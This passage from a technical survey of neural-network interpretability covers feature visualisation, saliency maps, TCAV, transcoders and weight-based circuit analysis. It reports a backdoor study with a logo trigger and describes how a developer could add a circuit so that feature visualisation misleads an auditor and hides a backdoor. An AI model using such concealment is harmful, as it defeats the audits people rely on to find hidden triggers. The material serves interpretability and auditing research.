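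If the attribution method misses a feature in every case, that feature will also be missing from the summary, however many cases the analyst adds. For example, some clear TAL1 motifs scored zero in the 2017 DNA experiment, and a stretch that scores zero never becomes a seqlet. Averaging the aligned seqlets in a cluster can reduce random noise, because errors that differ from case to case tend to cancel out, but it cannot correct an error that recurs in every case.

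Noise can also enter through the software's settings. If fewer than 3 percent of windows pass TF-MoDISco's significance test, the default settings loosen the threshold until 3 percent do. Later steps filter out many of the resulting seqlets, but a motif's appearance does not prove that the network uses it. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, a 2026 study of mouse stem cells, checked whether networks trained on different parts of the data yielded the same motifs. The motif for Oct4, a protein central to stem cells, did not appear consistently. It had only 132 matches in the genome and poor support from binding experiments, so the researchers excluded it from further analysis.

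People also have to name the motifs, usually by comparing them with a database. *Mapping functional non-coding variation in individual human genomes* (2026) found that small differences in letter frequencies can change which database entry matches best. The researchers therefore assigned each motif to a family of similar entries by a weighted vote.

Finally, the summary depends on which cases the analyst explains. *CREsted*, a 2026 software package for modelling gene regulation, was used by its developers to find motifs in the 1,000 or 2,000 regions most specific to each cell type. That is a sensible way to learn what distinguishes the cell types, but it gives less weight to motifs active in all of them. The summary can also miss rare motifs, because TF-MoDISco disbands motifs with too few seqlets.

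The same is true of photographs. If the PASCAL VOC test images had contained no tagged pictures, SpRAy would have produced no group for the tag, though the classifier would still have called a tagged Ferrari a horse. Someone would have had to find or make a tagged picture to discover this.

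## Can a network be made to show what it looks for without being given an input?

A summary built from a dataset can miss features absent from the dataset. Activation maximisation, also known as feature visualisation, constructs an input rather than drawing on existing cases. The analyst chooses one output or hidden unit of a trained network, starts from random noise, and changes the noise step by step until the unit responds strongly. In a similar neuroscience experiment in the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that bars of light at certain angles made the cell fire.

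### Following the gradient upwards

If a(x) is the unit's activation for the input x, each step is

x ← x + ε × ∂a/∂x

where ε is a small step size. Training a network also follows gradients, but it changes the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes, the procedure may find only a local maximum.

Suppose the function is min(x1, x2) on the unit square and the starting point is (0.3, 0.8). Only x1 affects the output at first, so it rises to 0.8. Then both inputs rise roughly together to (1, 1), where the output is 1. For max(x1, x2), the same start leads to (0.3, 1), so the end point distinguishes the two functions, at least from this start. But the average (x1 + x2)/2 also ends at (1, 1), so the end point does not show whether the function needs both inputs to be high or just adds them up.

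With photographs, the plain procedure produces pictures that people can't recognize. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, applied it to the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier and got coloured static, which the classifier confidently labelled a bell pepper. An image has so many pixels that tiny, uncoordinated changes can add up to a strong response. The same procedure, started from a photograph of a school bus, can produce an almost identical picture that a network labels an ostrich. The static does excite the unit, but it shows little about how the unit responds to photographs.

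### How much of the picture comes from the network?

The usual remedy is to maximise a(x) - R(x), where R is a penalty, or regulariser, on images that look unnatural. Some penalties discourage extreme pixel values or large differences between neighbouring pixels. Other methods blur the image at each step, or randomly shift, rotate and rescale it so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) traces several of these techniques to papers from 2013 to 2015, and they remain in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines two penalties with random transformations to visualise features that a sparse autoencoder has found in a classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to re-express a layer's signals using few active units at a time.

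The penalty helps determine the answer. If the inputs of the minimum have no upper limit and R is λ(x1² + x2²), the best input is 1/(4λ) for both x1 and x2. The function makes the two inputs equal, and λ alone sets their size. In a photograph, the effects of the function and the penalty can't be separated this clearly. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the penalty acts as a hidden assumption about which images are likely, with probabilities proportional to exp(-R(x)). For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels favours smooth pictures, whatever the unit responds to.

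Using an image generator relies on a much stronger assumption. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The analyst optimises the code instead of the pixels, which limits the search to images the generator can produce. Earlier methods often scattered fragments of bell pepper across the picture, whereas the generator produces more coherent objects. When the result is a whole pepper, it is unclear whether the classifier has learned that shape or the generator has supplied it.

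Two of their experiments suggest that the network does influence the synthesised images. In one, they trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the synthesised images had swapped colours too, although the generator had learned from normal photographs. In the other, they synthesised images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned one. The second result is especially convincing because they formed a hypothesis from a synthesised image and tested it on a real photograph.

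A different approach keeps the picture close to real photographs as the network represents them. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes reference photographs of a class and adjusts a synthesised image until its activations in several layers have nearly the same distribution as those of the references. In a test on ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, the network correctly labelled 99.9 percent of the pictures VITAL synthesised for it. The figure was 29.4 percent for MACO, which fixes the strengths of an image's spatial frequencies at typical values and optimises only their alignment. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 66.6 percent of VITAL's pictures and 12.9 percent of MACO's. However, the references come from the target class, so some of this success may reflect the photographs more than what the classifier needs.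 For hidden units, VITAL also weights the activations by their relevance to the unit, which helps to keep out background such as grass.

Other recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt so that the diffusion model Stable Diffusion draws pictures that activate chosen neurons. Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can steer the generator only towards things that words can describe. Their method, EnergyDPS, instead estimates the finished picture at each step and nudges the image along the gradient of the unit's activation. It aims to draw samples from

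q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β a(x))

where p(x) is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images and β controls how strongly the unit's preference counts. For 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, four people rated how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and a prompt-based method 1.95, with similar activation levels for all three. The ratings measure clarity, not whether the raters understood the feature correctly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images could hide unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

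Without such a preference, the images can be far more extreme than natural ones. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) synthesised pictures for a model that predicts brain activity, and those made for a face-selective region raised its predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. Researchers still mostly judge such pictures by eye because, according to *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), there is no accepted measure of how interpretable they are to people.

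### An argument against maps for single inputs

Akhtar and Jalwana developed a related method because they distrust saliency maps, the heatmaps that mark the important pixels of one image. They argue that such maps may depend so weakly on the classifier that a method gives nearly the same map for two images from separate regions of the input space, even though the classifier behaves very differently in those regions. For example, a panda on a chair and a queen on a throne may get similar maps if their silhouettes are alike.

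The second step of the argument is to define a perfect map. Someone who already knows that an image shows a panda is in effect asking which pixels make it a panda, and the ideal answer is the panda's outline. But that outline would suit a "canonical classifier" equally well, an imaginary classifier that gives the known label a probability close to 1. A method designed to produce neat outlines may therefore explain the canonical classifier instead of the real one.

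Guided backpropagation does fail in this way, producing sharp outlines that barely change with the class or the network's weights. But the argument shows only that maps for single inputs can fail like this, and many do not. For the minimum with the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1 in one region and all of it to x2 in the other, so it reflects the difference between the regions. Integrated Gradients uses the class label only to select which output to explain. Similar maps for the panda and the queen could also be correct, if the classifier relies on the silhouette in both cases.

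The argument also applies to pictures of a whole class, because an ideal picture of a castle would suit the canonical classifier too.

### The input-agnostic mapper

Akhtar and Jalwana define an input-agnostic saliency mapper as a function that takes a concept and returns an image, which must visualise the concept in a way people can understand. The mapper depends on the classifier and the distribution of its training data. In their experiments, the concepts are class labels. The mapper may return a different image each time because a concept can look many ways.

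The method looks for one pattern, ν, that pushes many different images towards the chosen class when subtracted from them. It starts with a black image as ν and repeats these steps 650 times:

1. Draw 128 sample images, subtract ν from each, and clip any pixel values that fall outside the valid range.
2. For each altered image, compute the gradient of the classification loss for the chosen class, which is low when the classifier gives that class a high probability. Average the 128 gradients.
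3. Combine this average with those from earlier rounds and rescale it pixel by pixel, following Adam, a standard training algorithm. Call the result v.
4. Check whether adding v to ν or subtracting it makes the classifier more likely to assign the chosen class to the altered images, and keep the better option.
5. If the length of ν (the square root of the sum of its squared values) exceeds 30, shrink it to 30.

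Averaging works because moving images against the average gradient of the loss raises the probability of the class. The limit on length stops a few influential pixels from dominating. Akhtar and Jalwana credit this limit with producing coherent shapes.

A refinement stage then removes noise. The analyst runs ν itself through the classifier, stretches the activations of the convolutional layers to the size of the image, and scales them to between 0 and 1. Over 150 further iterations, the optimisation keeps the loss low while penalising the parts of ν where these activations are weak. The main algorithm then runs again from the cleaned pattern, and the whole cycle runs twice. On a single graphics card, one picture takes about 19 minutes with VGG-16 as the classifier and 14 with ResNet-50.

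The published algorithm subtracts ν from the images, so ν should contain the class's features with their signs reversed, like a photographic negative. The paper displays ν as a picture of the class but does not mention reversing the signs back.

### Results on ImageNet and on backdoors

The evaluation covered ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with ten pictures per class from each of the two classifiers. To measure whether a target classifier t recognises pictures made from a source classifier s, Akhtar and Jalwana adapted a score for image generators:

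M(t|s) = exp(average of KL(P_cond ‖ P_marg)) / L

P_cond is the target's prediction for one picture, and P_marg is its pooled prediction over the pictures. KL measures how far apart the two are, and L is the number of classes. The score runs from 1/L to 1, and is high when the target assigns each picture confidently to its class.

| Source of the pictures | Target VGG-16 | Target ResNet-50 | Target DenseNet-121 |
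|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

(The paper gives an average of 0.89 for the second row, but its three scores average 0.87.)

The scores of 0.99 are unsurprising, since the method optimised the pictures for those same classifiers. The other scores show that the patterns are not just static that a single network happens to respond to. But the test was fairly easy, because the target had to choose among ten classes instead of 1,000. Pictures also score higher when they show features that classifiers share, so one that revealed a peculiarity of VGG-16 would probably score worse on the other two, although it would be more useful to someone investigating VGG-16. The paper calls the method the first of its kind and does not compare it with activation maximisation, its closest relative.

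The backdoor study tested more directly whether the pictures show something specific to one network. Akhtar and Jalwana trained three VGG-16 classifiers to behave normally on clean images but to output a chosen label whenever a trigger appeared. In one, a Nike logo made the classifier label any image a castle. Its picture for "castle" contained a visible trace of the logo, and the pictures for the other two classifiers also showed their triggers. A heatmap of a clean photograph could not have shown the logo, because the logo would not be in the photograph.

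However, the researchers knew which class to inspect and what to look for. At 19 minutes per picture, an auditor would need about 13 days to check all 1,000 classes on the same hardware. The study covers only visible triggers and gives no false-alarm rate for clean classifiers. Benchmarks that plant many faults can compare such tools with attributions and are a better basis for judging how often the approach works.

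### Does the method do without data?

Akhtar and Jalwana object to explanations that depend on a dataset, but their own algorithm requires a set of sample images from the distribution on which the classifier was trained, and averages gradients over them. Although their abstract describes the method as using an "unrestricted data distribution", their definition and conclusion both refer to the training distribution.

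In the running example, the average gradient depends on the samples. If x1 and x2 are both uniform between 0 and 1, the average gradient of the minimum is (1/2, 1/2). If x2 ranges from 0 to 2 instead, it is (3/4, 1/4), though the rescaling in step 3 could hide some of this difference. Different functions can also have the same average gradient. With both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the minimum, the maximum and the average of the two inputs do, so the method would give x1 and x2 equal weight for all three.

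The method is therefore a dataset-level explanation. It needs less from its data than the methods that group attributions, because the samples do not have to include the class or the trigger. It is unclear how much the pictures depend on the samples. The researchers could have tested this by repeating the experiment with noise or with photographs from another collection.

### Concepts chosen by people

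Another approach starts from a concept a person chooses, such as stripes. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how sensitive a class is to the concept across many inputs. The analyst collects examples of the concept and some random images, runs them through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction in which this classifier's score rises fastest. For each image of a class, such as zebra, the analyst checks whether moving the layer's activations slightly along this vector would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would.

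If the concept is "x1 is high" and the layer is the input itself, v is (1, 0). The score is 1/2 for both the minimum and the maximum, because raising x1 raises the output in half of all cases, and 1 for the average of the two inputs. So TCAV can show that the output depends on a concept only in some cases, but not which cases. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect.

The result is easy to read because it concerns a familiar concept, but the analyst has to think of the concept and find examples of it, so a feature that nobody suspects, such as a Nike logo, would go untested. The vector may also represent a background that the examples share, such as grassland in pictures of stripes. Activation maximisation can partly check what the vector represents. *Probing the Probes* (2025) synthesises images whose activations point in the same direction as v. For six concepts, including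 boats, cats and pool tables, the images showed exaggerated features related to the concept, though some were hard to interpret.

### Can people predict a network from its pictures?

If synthesised images explain a unit, people who see them should be able to predict how it responds to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using groups of units in the classifier Inception V1. Participants saw reference images for a group and chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. With synthesised references they were right 82 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With photographs that strongly activated the group, they were right 92 percent of the time, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average.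 Experts did no better than lay people. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65 percent for synthesised images and 73 percent for photographs.

The task may have favoured photographs, because participants had to match the references to other photographs. But synthesised images were no more helpful than photographs in a second test, of how well people can tell what causes a unit's response. Synthesised images should be better at isolating the cause. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, for example, so a set of photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit detects. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered one of two square patches in a photograph and asked participants which version still activated the unit more. Participants were right about 67 percent of the time with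 synthesised images, about the same with photographs or a mixture, and 60 percent of the time with no references.

These experiments used a 2017 method and an old network, but newer networks do not seem to be easier to understand in this way. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that larger models, larger datasets, different architectures and different training schemes did not make individual units more interpretable. Newer methods for synthesising images may help. In a study with 58 participants, Görgün and colleagues found that people's own descriptions of VITAL pictures were closer to the correct class than their descriptions of pictures from older methods, although naming a picture is a different task from predicting what a network will do.

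### What a maximum leaves out

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved that better pictures alone would not solve the problem. An analyst who knows a function's highest and lowest values, and the inputs that produce them, can guess the midpoint of those values for every other input and never be wrong by more than half the range. No other way of using this information guarantees a smaller error, even if the analyst also knows that the function is a neural network or that it never decreases when an input rises.

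The minimum and maximum of two numbers illustrate this. Both functions reach 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). At (0, 1), the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1, so any guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Even linear models have this problem when there is more than one input. The functions 0.9x1 + 0.1x2 and 0.1x1 + 0.9x2 have the same extreme points and values on the unit square, but the first depends mostly on x1 and the second mostly on x2. Like the impossibility theorem for attributions, this is a worst-case result, so it is compatible with people's better-than-chance predictions in the experiments.

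Geirhos and colleagues also compared how Inception V1 processes photographs and synthesised images of the same class. They measured the similarity of the activations in each layer on a scale where 1 is typical of two photographs from the same class and 0 is typical of two from different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the later layers. The network therefore processes these images mostly differently from photographs, even though it reaches the same output. VITAL would probably do better on this test because it is designed to match activations in several layers.

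Someone who controls the network can exploit the difference between photographs and synthesised images. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit that detects which kind of image the network is given. In one example, the modified unit responded to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produced a picture of a donut. When they altered every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A developer could try the same method to hide a backdoor from an auditor who relies on synthesised pictures.

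They therefore recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside real examples. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) combines the two. For each feature, it shows a model both photographs with high and low activations and reconstructions in which the feature has been turned down or up. The model describes the feature in one sentence, and a second prompt tests the description by asking which of two images activates the feature more.

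## Can a network's dependence on its inputs be read from its weights?

A network's weights are the same whatever input it processes, so an explanation read from them alone would describe the whole model without a choice of dataset. This works in a linear model, where each weight is the coefficient of one input. In a network with hidden units, each input reaches the output by several routes, so the analyst must decide how to combine the weights along them.

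### Networks with one hidden layer

Let w_ij be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j the weight from that unit to the output. Garson (1991), in *Interpreting Neural-Network Connection Weights*, treats |v_j| as the importance of unit j and divides it among the inputs in proportion to the size of their weights into that unit:

G_i = (1/V) × sum over j of |v_j| × |w_ij| / (|w_1j| + … + |w_nj|)

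where V is the sum of all the |v_j|, so that the shares add up to 1.

Garson's algorithm ignores signs, so routes that cancel each other count as if they added up. If an input feeds two identical hidden units whose output weights are 1 and -1, it has no effect on the output, but it still gets a positive share. Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the "Black Box"*, proposed keeping the signs. Their connection weight multiplies the two weights on each route and adds up the products:

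O_i = sum over j of w_ij × v_j

With the two identical units, the products cancel and the connection weight is 0.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004) compared these and several other methods on simulated data, where they knew how strongly each input was related to the output. The average similarity between the true ranking of the inputs and the ranking by connection weights was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's algorithm did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other. However, the test favored connection weights, because the simulated relationships were linear and the method treats a network as if it were linear.

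The minimum of two numbers is a harder case. As long as the inputs are not negative, a network with one hidden layer can compute it as

min(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) - ReLU(x1 - x2)

The input x1 has two routes to the output, with products 1 and -1, which sum to a connection weight of 0. The input x2 has one route, with the product (-1) × (-1) = 1. These weights imply that the output depends only on x2, which is correct when x1 is the larger input, because both units are then on. When x1 is smaller, the second unit is off, so only the first route from x1 remains and the output is x1.

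The coefficients in each linear region depend on which units are on, but connection weights are calculated as if every unit were always on. They also leave out the biases, which help determine whether a unit ever turns on.

| Network | Garson's shares | Connection weights |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, as ReLU(x1) - ReLU(x1 - x2) | 75%, 25% | 0, 1 |
| Minimum, as ReLU(x2) - ReLU(x2 - x1) | 25%, 75% | 1, 0 |
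| Minimum, as ½[ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) - ReLU(x1 - x2) - ReLU(x2 - x1)] | 50%, 50% | ½, ½ |
| Maximum, as ½[ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1)] | 50%, 50% | ½, ½ |
| Average, as ½ReLU(x1) + ½ReLU(x2) | 50%, 50% | ½, ½ |
| First network plus 100 × ReLU(x1 + x2 - 5) | 50.5%, 49.5% | 100, 101 |

The first three networks compute the same function but get three different explanations. The next two get the same explanation as the third, although they compute different functions from it. In the last network, one unit accounts for nearly all of the connection weights but never turns on when both inputs are between 0 and 1, so the network also computes the minimum.

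One correction is to multiply each route by the share of cases in which its hidden unit is on. For independent inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the unit ReLU(x1 - x2) is on half the time and the added unit is never on, so all four versions of the minimum get (½, ½). But the corrected numbers are just the average gradient, which depends on the data. Like the input-agnostic mapper, it also does not distinguish the minimum from the maximum.

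### Weights between internal features

In a deeper network, multiplying the weights from input to output ignores several layers of ReLUs, and the error can grow with each layer. Research on language models has mostly avoided this problem by measuring the connection between one internal unit and a later one, with no nonlinearity in between.

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back. Within a layer, attention copies information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately using a layer of hidden neurons.

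A transcoder imitates one MLP with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active on any token. These units are usually called features. Each feature t has an encoder vector, which it reads with, and a decoder vector, which it writes with. Its activation comes from the dot product of the encoder vector and the residual stream, followed by a nonlinearity such as a ReLU. The feature then adds its activation times the decoder vector to the stream. The direct contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t on a given token is therefore

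activation(s) × [decoder(s) · encoder(t)]

Researchers call the product in square brackets a virtual weight, and it is the same for every text. Unlike a connection weight, it can be used without assuming that any unit is on, because the formula multiplies it by the observed activation.

Dunefsky and colleagues published this decomposition in 2024. Ge, Zhu and colleagues introduced transcoders in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), and combined them with sparse autoencoders to make the routes through the MLPs, and through the part of attention that determines what it copies, strictly linear. They could then calculate each feature's effect without approximating any nonlinearity.

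The formula covers only a feature's direct effect. A feature can also act through intermediate features or through attention, and how much attention copies depends on the text. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt" and copying it. A fixed weight can link the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it does not explain why attention picked out that word.

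### Interference

A network usually represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and the network had to represent three features. Their directions could be 120 degrees apart, each of length 1, with every feature reading and writing along its own direction. The virtual weight between any two different features would then be -½. If the three never occur together, these weights have no effect, because when one feature is present, the units that detect the other two receive a negative number and stay off. But the features would seem to inhibit one another to anyone reading the weights.

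Anthropic's interpretability team described this problem in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, an article on its website Transformer Circuits Thread. The team used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight from s to t is then

V_st = [sum over layers l of decoder(s, l)] · encoder(t)

where l runs over the layers from s up to, but not including, t. With millions of features, nearly every pair has some weight between them, and two features that are never active together can have a large one. Such weights are called interference. In an 18-layer model, the researchers listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that prompts the model to name a game. Many of the features on the list had no clear connection with games.

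The simpler of their two remedies was to study a narrow task. They ran the model Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining weights made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5.

The other remedy uses average activations over a large body of text. Target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, is

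TWERA_st = V_st × E[a_s × a_t] / E[a_t]

where a_s and a_t are the two activations and E is an average over the text. The fraction is the average activation of s, counting each token in proportion to how active t is. If the two features are never active together, TWERA is 0, however large the weight. On the game feature, this removed many unrelated connections and kept the most interpretable ones.

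Besides removing interference, TWERA can change how connections rank by taking into account how active their source features are. If one pair of features has a weight of 2 and the source's weighted average activation is 0.1, its TWERA is 0.2. A pair with a weight of 0.05 and a weighted average activation of 20 has a TWERA of 1, so it ranks higher although its weight is 40 times smaller. Transformer Circuits Thread reports that many extremely small weights have high TWERA values, so the ranking relies heavily on the data.

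TWERA also handles inhibition badly. In the minimum, x2 inhibits the unit ReLU(x1 - x2), whose input weights are 1 and -1. If we treat the inputs as independent features, uniform between 0 and 1, TWERA gives x1 ¾ and x2 only -¼. x2 has its strongest effect when it is large enough to turn the unit off, but TWERA leaves out those cases. If one feature always silenced another completely, they would never be active together and TWERA would be 0, even if the network depended on that weight.

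### Interference in a trained network

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) tested whether these puzzling weights are useless or harmful in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights that directly connect tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features and possible next tokens.

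One of these weights is a clear case of interference. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest weight from "IN" to a next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it.

The researchers scored each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the rise in the model's average error when they remove it, and is negative for harmful weights. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

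effectiveness = ½ × E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and Var_p is their variance under the probabilities p that the model assigns to those tokens. A weight that raises every score equally has an effectiveness of 0, because the probabilities stay the same. A weight that raises only the score of a token with probability 0 also has an effectiveness of 0.

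The size of a weight was a poor guide to either score. For the weights from "IN", the median size was about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness was 10,000 times smaller than the highest. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text, however, were helpful and pointed to Chinese characters and punctuation.

A large weight can mislead even when it is active, as a feature for line breaks in computer code shows. The feature's largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but position also reached it through attention, with nearly the opposite effect. The two effects added up to a roughly constant amount, so reading either route separately would wrongly suggest that the feature responds to a token's position. It relied instead on attention to nearby code words such as "public", and strong negative weights kept it from responding to other kinds of white space.

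Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights increased the model's loss by only about 0.01, or about a 1 percent drop in the typical probability it gave to the correct next token. Removing 85 percent increased the loss by 0.07 and still left tens of millions of weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average, though many of the effects were tiny. The most helpful 2.43 percent of weights accounted for an estimated 90 percent of the total help, but that is still more than twice the number of parameters in the original model.

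Filtering out interference is therefore not enough to make even a one-layer model readable. The researchers think different units might help, such as tokens grouped by language or part of speech. Others instead train networks to have few nonzero weights. The filter also depends on data, because the researchers measured effectiveness on about 537 million tokens of training text.

### WeightLens

WeightLens, which *Circuit Insights* introduced in October 2025, tries to describe transcoder features without a dataset. It works from the earliest layer to the latest and describes each feature in three steps:

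1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the vector of every token in the vocabulary. Tokens whose results are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model, become candidates. A similar calculation with the decoder vector finds tokens that the feature promotes in the output.
2. Find earlier features whose virtual weights to this one are at least 3 standard deviations from the average, and add the tokens that describe them to the candidates.
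3. Run the model on each candidate token alone and keep those that activate the feature. Merge different forms of the same word.

The second step can find tokens that the first one misses. A feature in layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B model responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the largest direct weights to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. A feature in layer 18 has an extremely strong connection to it, and that earlier feature's direct weights correctly point to "All", "all" and "ALL".

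WeightLens does use inputs in its third step, but only single candidate tokens identified from the weights. Without this step, mistakes in early layers would carry over to later ones.

The researchers compared WeightLens with two methods in which a language model describes a feature after seeing the texts that activate it most. Another language model helped score the descriptions from 0 to 1 on four measures. Clarity is high if new texts written from the description activate the feature. Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on existing texts that match the description than on others. Purity is high if the feature is active only on matching texts. Faithfulness measures whether turning the feature up or down changes the model's output as the description suggests. The table shows scores averaged over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B.

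| Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia descriptions | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens matches or beats the other methods on the first two measures. Its lower purity suggests that it finds real triggers but misses others. All three methods score close to zero on faithfulness, which *Circuit Insights* attributes partly to the small effect of a single transcoder feature on the output.

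WeightLens found a valid description for 58.8 percent of the features in GPT-2, 32.7 percent in Gemma and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining features mostly depend on context, so no single token activates them reliably. These features are especially common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

A valid description can also be incomplete. One Gemma feature responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib and to the token "receptor". An earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" has a large weight to the matplotlib feature, but those words alone do not activate it. WeightLens therefore kept "receptor" and discarded the words related to plotting. The large weight did reflect a real dependence, but confirming this would have required text containing code.

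### Weights combined with data

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (September 2026) measured how much data adds to what can be read from a network's weights. They trained cross-layer transcoders on three vision transformers: CLIP, which learned from captioned images; DINO, which learned from unlabelled images; and a model trained on ImageNet labels. They call the transcoder features concepts and the network of weights between them a global concept circuit.

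To reduce interference, they multiplied each virtual weight by the share of the data in which both concepts were active:

combined weight = P(s and t both active) × V_st

They then tested whether the highest-ranked concepts mattered. For each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, they replaced the activations of the ten highest-ranked earlier concepts with their averages, which removes their information about a particular image. They compared rankings by the combined weight, by the raw weight alone, and by how often the concepts were active together. The table shows the models' accuracy afterwards, so a lower number means the concepts ranked highest mattered more.

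| Concepts removed | CLIP | DINO | Model trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by combined weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In all three models, the concepts identified from raw weights were slightly more important than those identified from co-activation, so the weights contain useful information. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The improvement was large for CLIP and the model trained on labels, but for DINO it was only 0.05 over raw weights. Differences of that size may be partly noise, since removing random concepts changed accuracy by 0.03 to 0.06 and improved CLIP's.

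These results are good evidence that raw weights are a poor guide to what a network does on ordinary photographs, but weaker evidence about what it would do on unusual ones, because the test measures accuracy on ordinary photographs. For example, the classifier in the backdoor study labelled anything with a Nike logo a castle. If none of the photographs contained the logo, a concept for the logo would never be active together with one for castles, and their combined weight would be zero. Removing the logo concept would not lower the accuracy either, so leaving it out of the ranking would not count as an error.

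The raw weight between the two concepts might still be large, but an analyst with only the weights would also see many other large weights, most of them harmless. Data without the logo could not show which ones mattered. Using data to remove interference also removes connections that the data never uses, and finding those connections was one of the main reasons for reading weights.

Chen and colleagues use the same two quantities to search for shortcuts. They look for concepts that have a high combined weight to a class but are rarely active in images of that class. In the model trained on labels, they found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier research had identified. The search can find a shortcut that is rare in images of a class, but only if the two concepts are active together somewhere in the data.

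To tell a hidden connection from interference, someone has to create an input that activates the earlier concept and check what happens. The weights can be used to choose which inputs to try, as in WeightLens. Some questions, however, can be answered from the weights without a dataset. In the network with the extra unit ReLU(x1 + x2 - 5), the range of the inputs limits x1 + x2 to at most 2, so the bias of -5 keeps the unit from ever turning on. Such a conclusion is much harder to reach in a deep network, where each unit's range depends on many others.

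### Language models that read weights

Researchers can train a language model to interpret a network's weights instead of designing a formula to combine them. *Weight Oracles* (October 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to interpret one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. A learned conversion turned each row of a weight matrix into an input the language model could process like a word, with a label showing which matrix the row came from.

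The researchers first trained the language model to predict a small network's output from its weights and an input. When the language model had to process a whole MLP at once, its accuracy stopped rising at 45 percent. It had learned to ignore the MLP's weights and use only the numbers that bypass the MLP, which was enough to get 45.1 percent right. The researchers then split the calculation into five steps. The language model did one multiplication by a weight matrix at a time, and ordinary software applied the nonlinearities. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99 percent. The language model could therefore learn the linear steps, but not how to chain them together through the nonlinearities.

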